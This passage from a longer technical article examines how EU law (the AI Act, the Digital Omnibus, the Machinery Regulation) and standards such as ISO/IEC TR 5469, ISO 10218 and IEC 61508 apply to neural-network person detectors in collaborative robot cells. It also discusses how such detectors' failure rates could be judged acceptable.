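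An AI system in a machine is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act if it is either a safety component or the machine itself, and if the product requires a third-party conformity assessment. The original Act would have imposed detailed requirements on such systems from August 2027, in addition to those of the Machinery Regulation.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. For high-risk systems in machinery, the Act's classification rule, its rule on testing in real-world conditions and some final provisions still apply directly. The Commission must instead add the detailed requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers granted by the law. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028.

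The new rules must reflect the Act's requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. They must also reflect its provisions on quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. For a person detector, the rules on data and monitoring could matter most. A manufacturer might have to explain why its training images represent the workers in a factory, and to keep checking for people the detector misses once it is in use.

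The Machinery Regulation may apply without these additions for up to 18 months between January 2027 and August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, stresses that the existing safety requirements apply in full during this period. Until the EU has machinery-specific AI standards, manufacturers that follow harmonised standards written for the AI Act are presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. EUROGIP gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of what the change covers, and expects the actual effect to depend on the Commission's delegated acts. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, reports that the change for machinery came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

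The omnibus also clarified that an AI system used only for convenience, quality control or performance optimisation is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. A network that speeds up the arm when the cell is empty would therefore be a safety component if it could miss a worker and let the arm hit them, even if the manufacturer described it as performance optimisation.

The dispute over "self-evolving" affects the AI Act too, because a system is high-risk under Article 6(1) only if the product needs third-party assessment. If a frozen detector built into a cobot doesn't need that assessment, it is not high-risk under that article, and the requirements planned for 2028 would not cover it. Whether detailed rules on training data apply to the network could therefore depend on how a court interprets "self-evolving" in another law. *Draft Guidelines on the classification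 of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) offers a general classification method for all sectors and leaves open whether more detailed guidance for each will follow.

### Where a person detector fits in ISO/IEC TR 5469

The law leaves most technical detail to standards. The most relevant document so far is ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, *Functional safety and AI systems*. It is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. It covers using AI to carry out a safety function, using a conventional safety function to protect people from equipment that AI controls, and using AI to design a safety function.

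The report divides these uses further into usage levels. The cobot examples in this table are illustrations:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in a cobot cell |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system and able to make its decisions automatically | A CNN stops the arm when it detects a person |
| A2 | Part of the safety system but unable to make those decisions | A network helps diagnose a faulty camera |
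| B1 | Used only in development, with automatic decisions | A program sets the protective field without review |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automatic decisions | A program proposes a field for an engineer to review |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | A planner moves the arm away from workers, so that the scanner has to stop it less often |
| D | Separated so that it cannot affect the safety function | A network inspects finished parts |

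The camera that Bajrami and colleagues used to help design a protective field would be at level B2, because a safety engineer reviewed each proposal. The detectors in S2DeMa and the Fraunhofer laboratory would be at level A1, and so would any network that can cancel a scanner's stop.

A separate classification describes how well engineers can assess the technology. They can develop and check Class I technology with existing functional safety standards. Class II technology doesn't fully fit those standards, but additional methods can show that it has the necessary properties. For Class III, no known set of methods is sufficient. The class depends on the available evidence as well as the type of network. A small network like those in ACAS Xu, with a few physical inputs and a clear specification, could arguably be in Class I for a property that a verifier has proved.

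A person-detecting CNN doesn't fit Class I, because there is no specification of "person" to test the network against. Choosing between Class II and Class III is harder. Engineers can argue that tests in difficult conditions, conformal prediction, monitors for unfamiliar images and a second sensor are together sufficient for Class II. This argument currently looks weak for a single camera that has to meet PL d on its own, so Class III seems the safer choice. If a certified scanner can always stop the arm, the same network could move to level C, where it needs much less evidence.

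ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Part 1 contains requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples of application. Part 3 was still a draft when a committee vote on it closed in April 2026. Unlike a technical report, a technical specification can set requirements. The aim is to turn the earlier report's general approach into something assessors can check, so a developer would have to justify the chosen usage level and class and provide matching evidence. But a detector that follows TS 22440 would not be presumed to comply with the EU's Machinery Regulation, because only harmonised standards and the Commission's common specifications give that presumption.

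### What the robot standards leave out

ISO 10218:2025 has no separate requirements for learned safety functions. An engineer who uses a CNN to maintain the separation distance therefore has to meet the same performance level as one who uses a scanner. The standard doesn't specify what evidence about training data or people the network fails to detect would be enough to show that the CNN meets that level.

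The software requirements in ISO 13849-1:2023 assume that people write the program's logic. An assessor can apply them to the code that loads the camera image and runs the network, but they include no method for judging the network's weights. ISO/TR 22100-5, a 2021 report on machine learning in machinery, covers risk assessment for machines that use learning in their ordinary work, but excludes safety sensors and other safety-related parts of control systems.

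European standards bodies have been slow to address AI safety functions. In January 2025, the Commission asked them for new machinery standards, including some for AI-powered safety features. That April, a representative of the European standards organisations knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI, and suggested that this might be because few machines used it for safety. A year later, the Commission was reviewing around 670 existing standards and planned to restrict their legal effect where they did not cover the new AI requirements. A manufacturer could then follow one of these standards in full and still have to show separately that its learned detector meets the AI requirements.

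The United States has no equivalent of Part A for cobots. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, has no specific standard for robots and relies on general rules about machine guarding and on employers' duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards. ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the national version of ISO 10218, is voluntary. Customers and insurers may still insist on certification, such as the UL 1740 certificate for the SR-1. An American manufacturer is therefore freer to introduce a learned detector without independent assessment, but it may find it harder to predict what evidence a regulator or court would expect after an accident.

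### Can a probabilistic detector ever be acceptable?

The software part of IEC 61508 lists artificial intelligence as "not recommended" for SIL 2 and above, but the entry concerns AI that corrects faults in a running system, not AI that recognises people. People sometimes cite the standard to object to learned detectors, on the grounds that a safety function should be certain and a network gives only a probable answer. A developer may also use a technique that is not recommended if they can justify it to the assessor.

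Certainty can't be the requirement, because every performance level allows conventional hardware some rate of dangerous failure. Laser scanners are accepted even though a working scanner's measurement errors can occasionally exceed the margin designers add to the protective field. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 cm, a 5 cm margin will be too small in about one measurement in 3.5 million.

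A reliable failure probability is harder to establish for a network than for a relay. Suppose a network always misses people in fire-protection suits. If someone in such a suit approaches the arm once every 10,000 hours, this fault causes 0.0001 dangerous failures per hour, 100 times the PL d limit. In a factory where nobody wears such suits, the same fault causes none. The rate can rise overnight if the factory changes what its workers wear, even though the detector stays the same.

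Hardware failure rates also depend on conditions, such as temperature and how often a device switches, but engineers usually know which conditions matter and can measure them. With a network, they may not learn that a type of clothing matters until the network has missed someone wearing it. Better testing will reveal more of these conditions, and a scanner also misses people outside its plane, but neither point provides a miss rate for a particular factory.

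European law includes a procedure for assessing learned safety functions, so they can be lawful, but it leaves open what evidence should be enough. When the Machinery Regulation was still a proposal, Mattiuzzo, Vock and Mössner (2021) argued in *Sichere Maschinen* that it should be checked for complete, clear and verifiable requirements on when AI may influence or carry out safety functions. The final text still leaves a notified body to decide how many people the system may fail to detect and how a manufacturer should count those failures.

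A notified body that approves such a detector would also have to approve a set of working conditions. The exida certificate for Sonair's ultrasonic sensor already depends on conditions of use, but an engineer can check most of those with a tape measure or a test cylinder. For a CNN, the conditions would include what people wear and how they move, and someone in the factory would have to notice when a new uniform or task falls outside those conditions.
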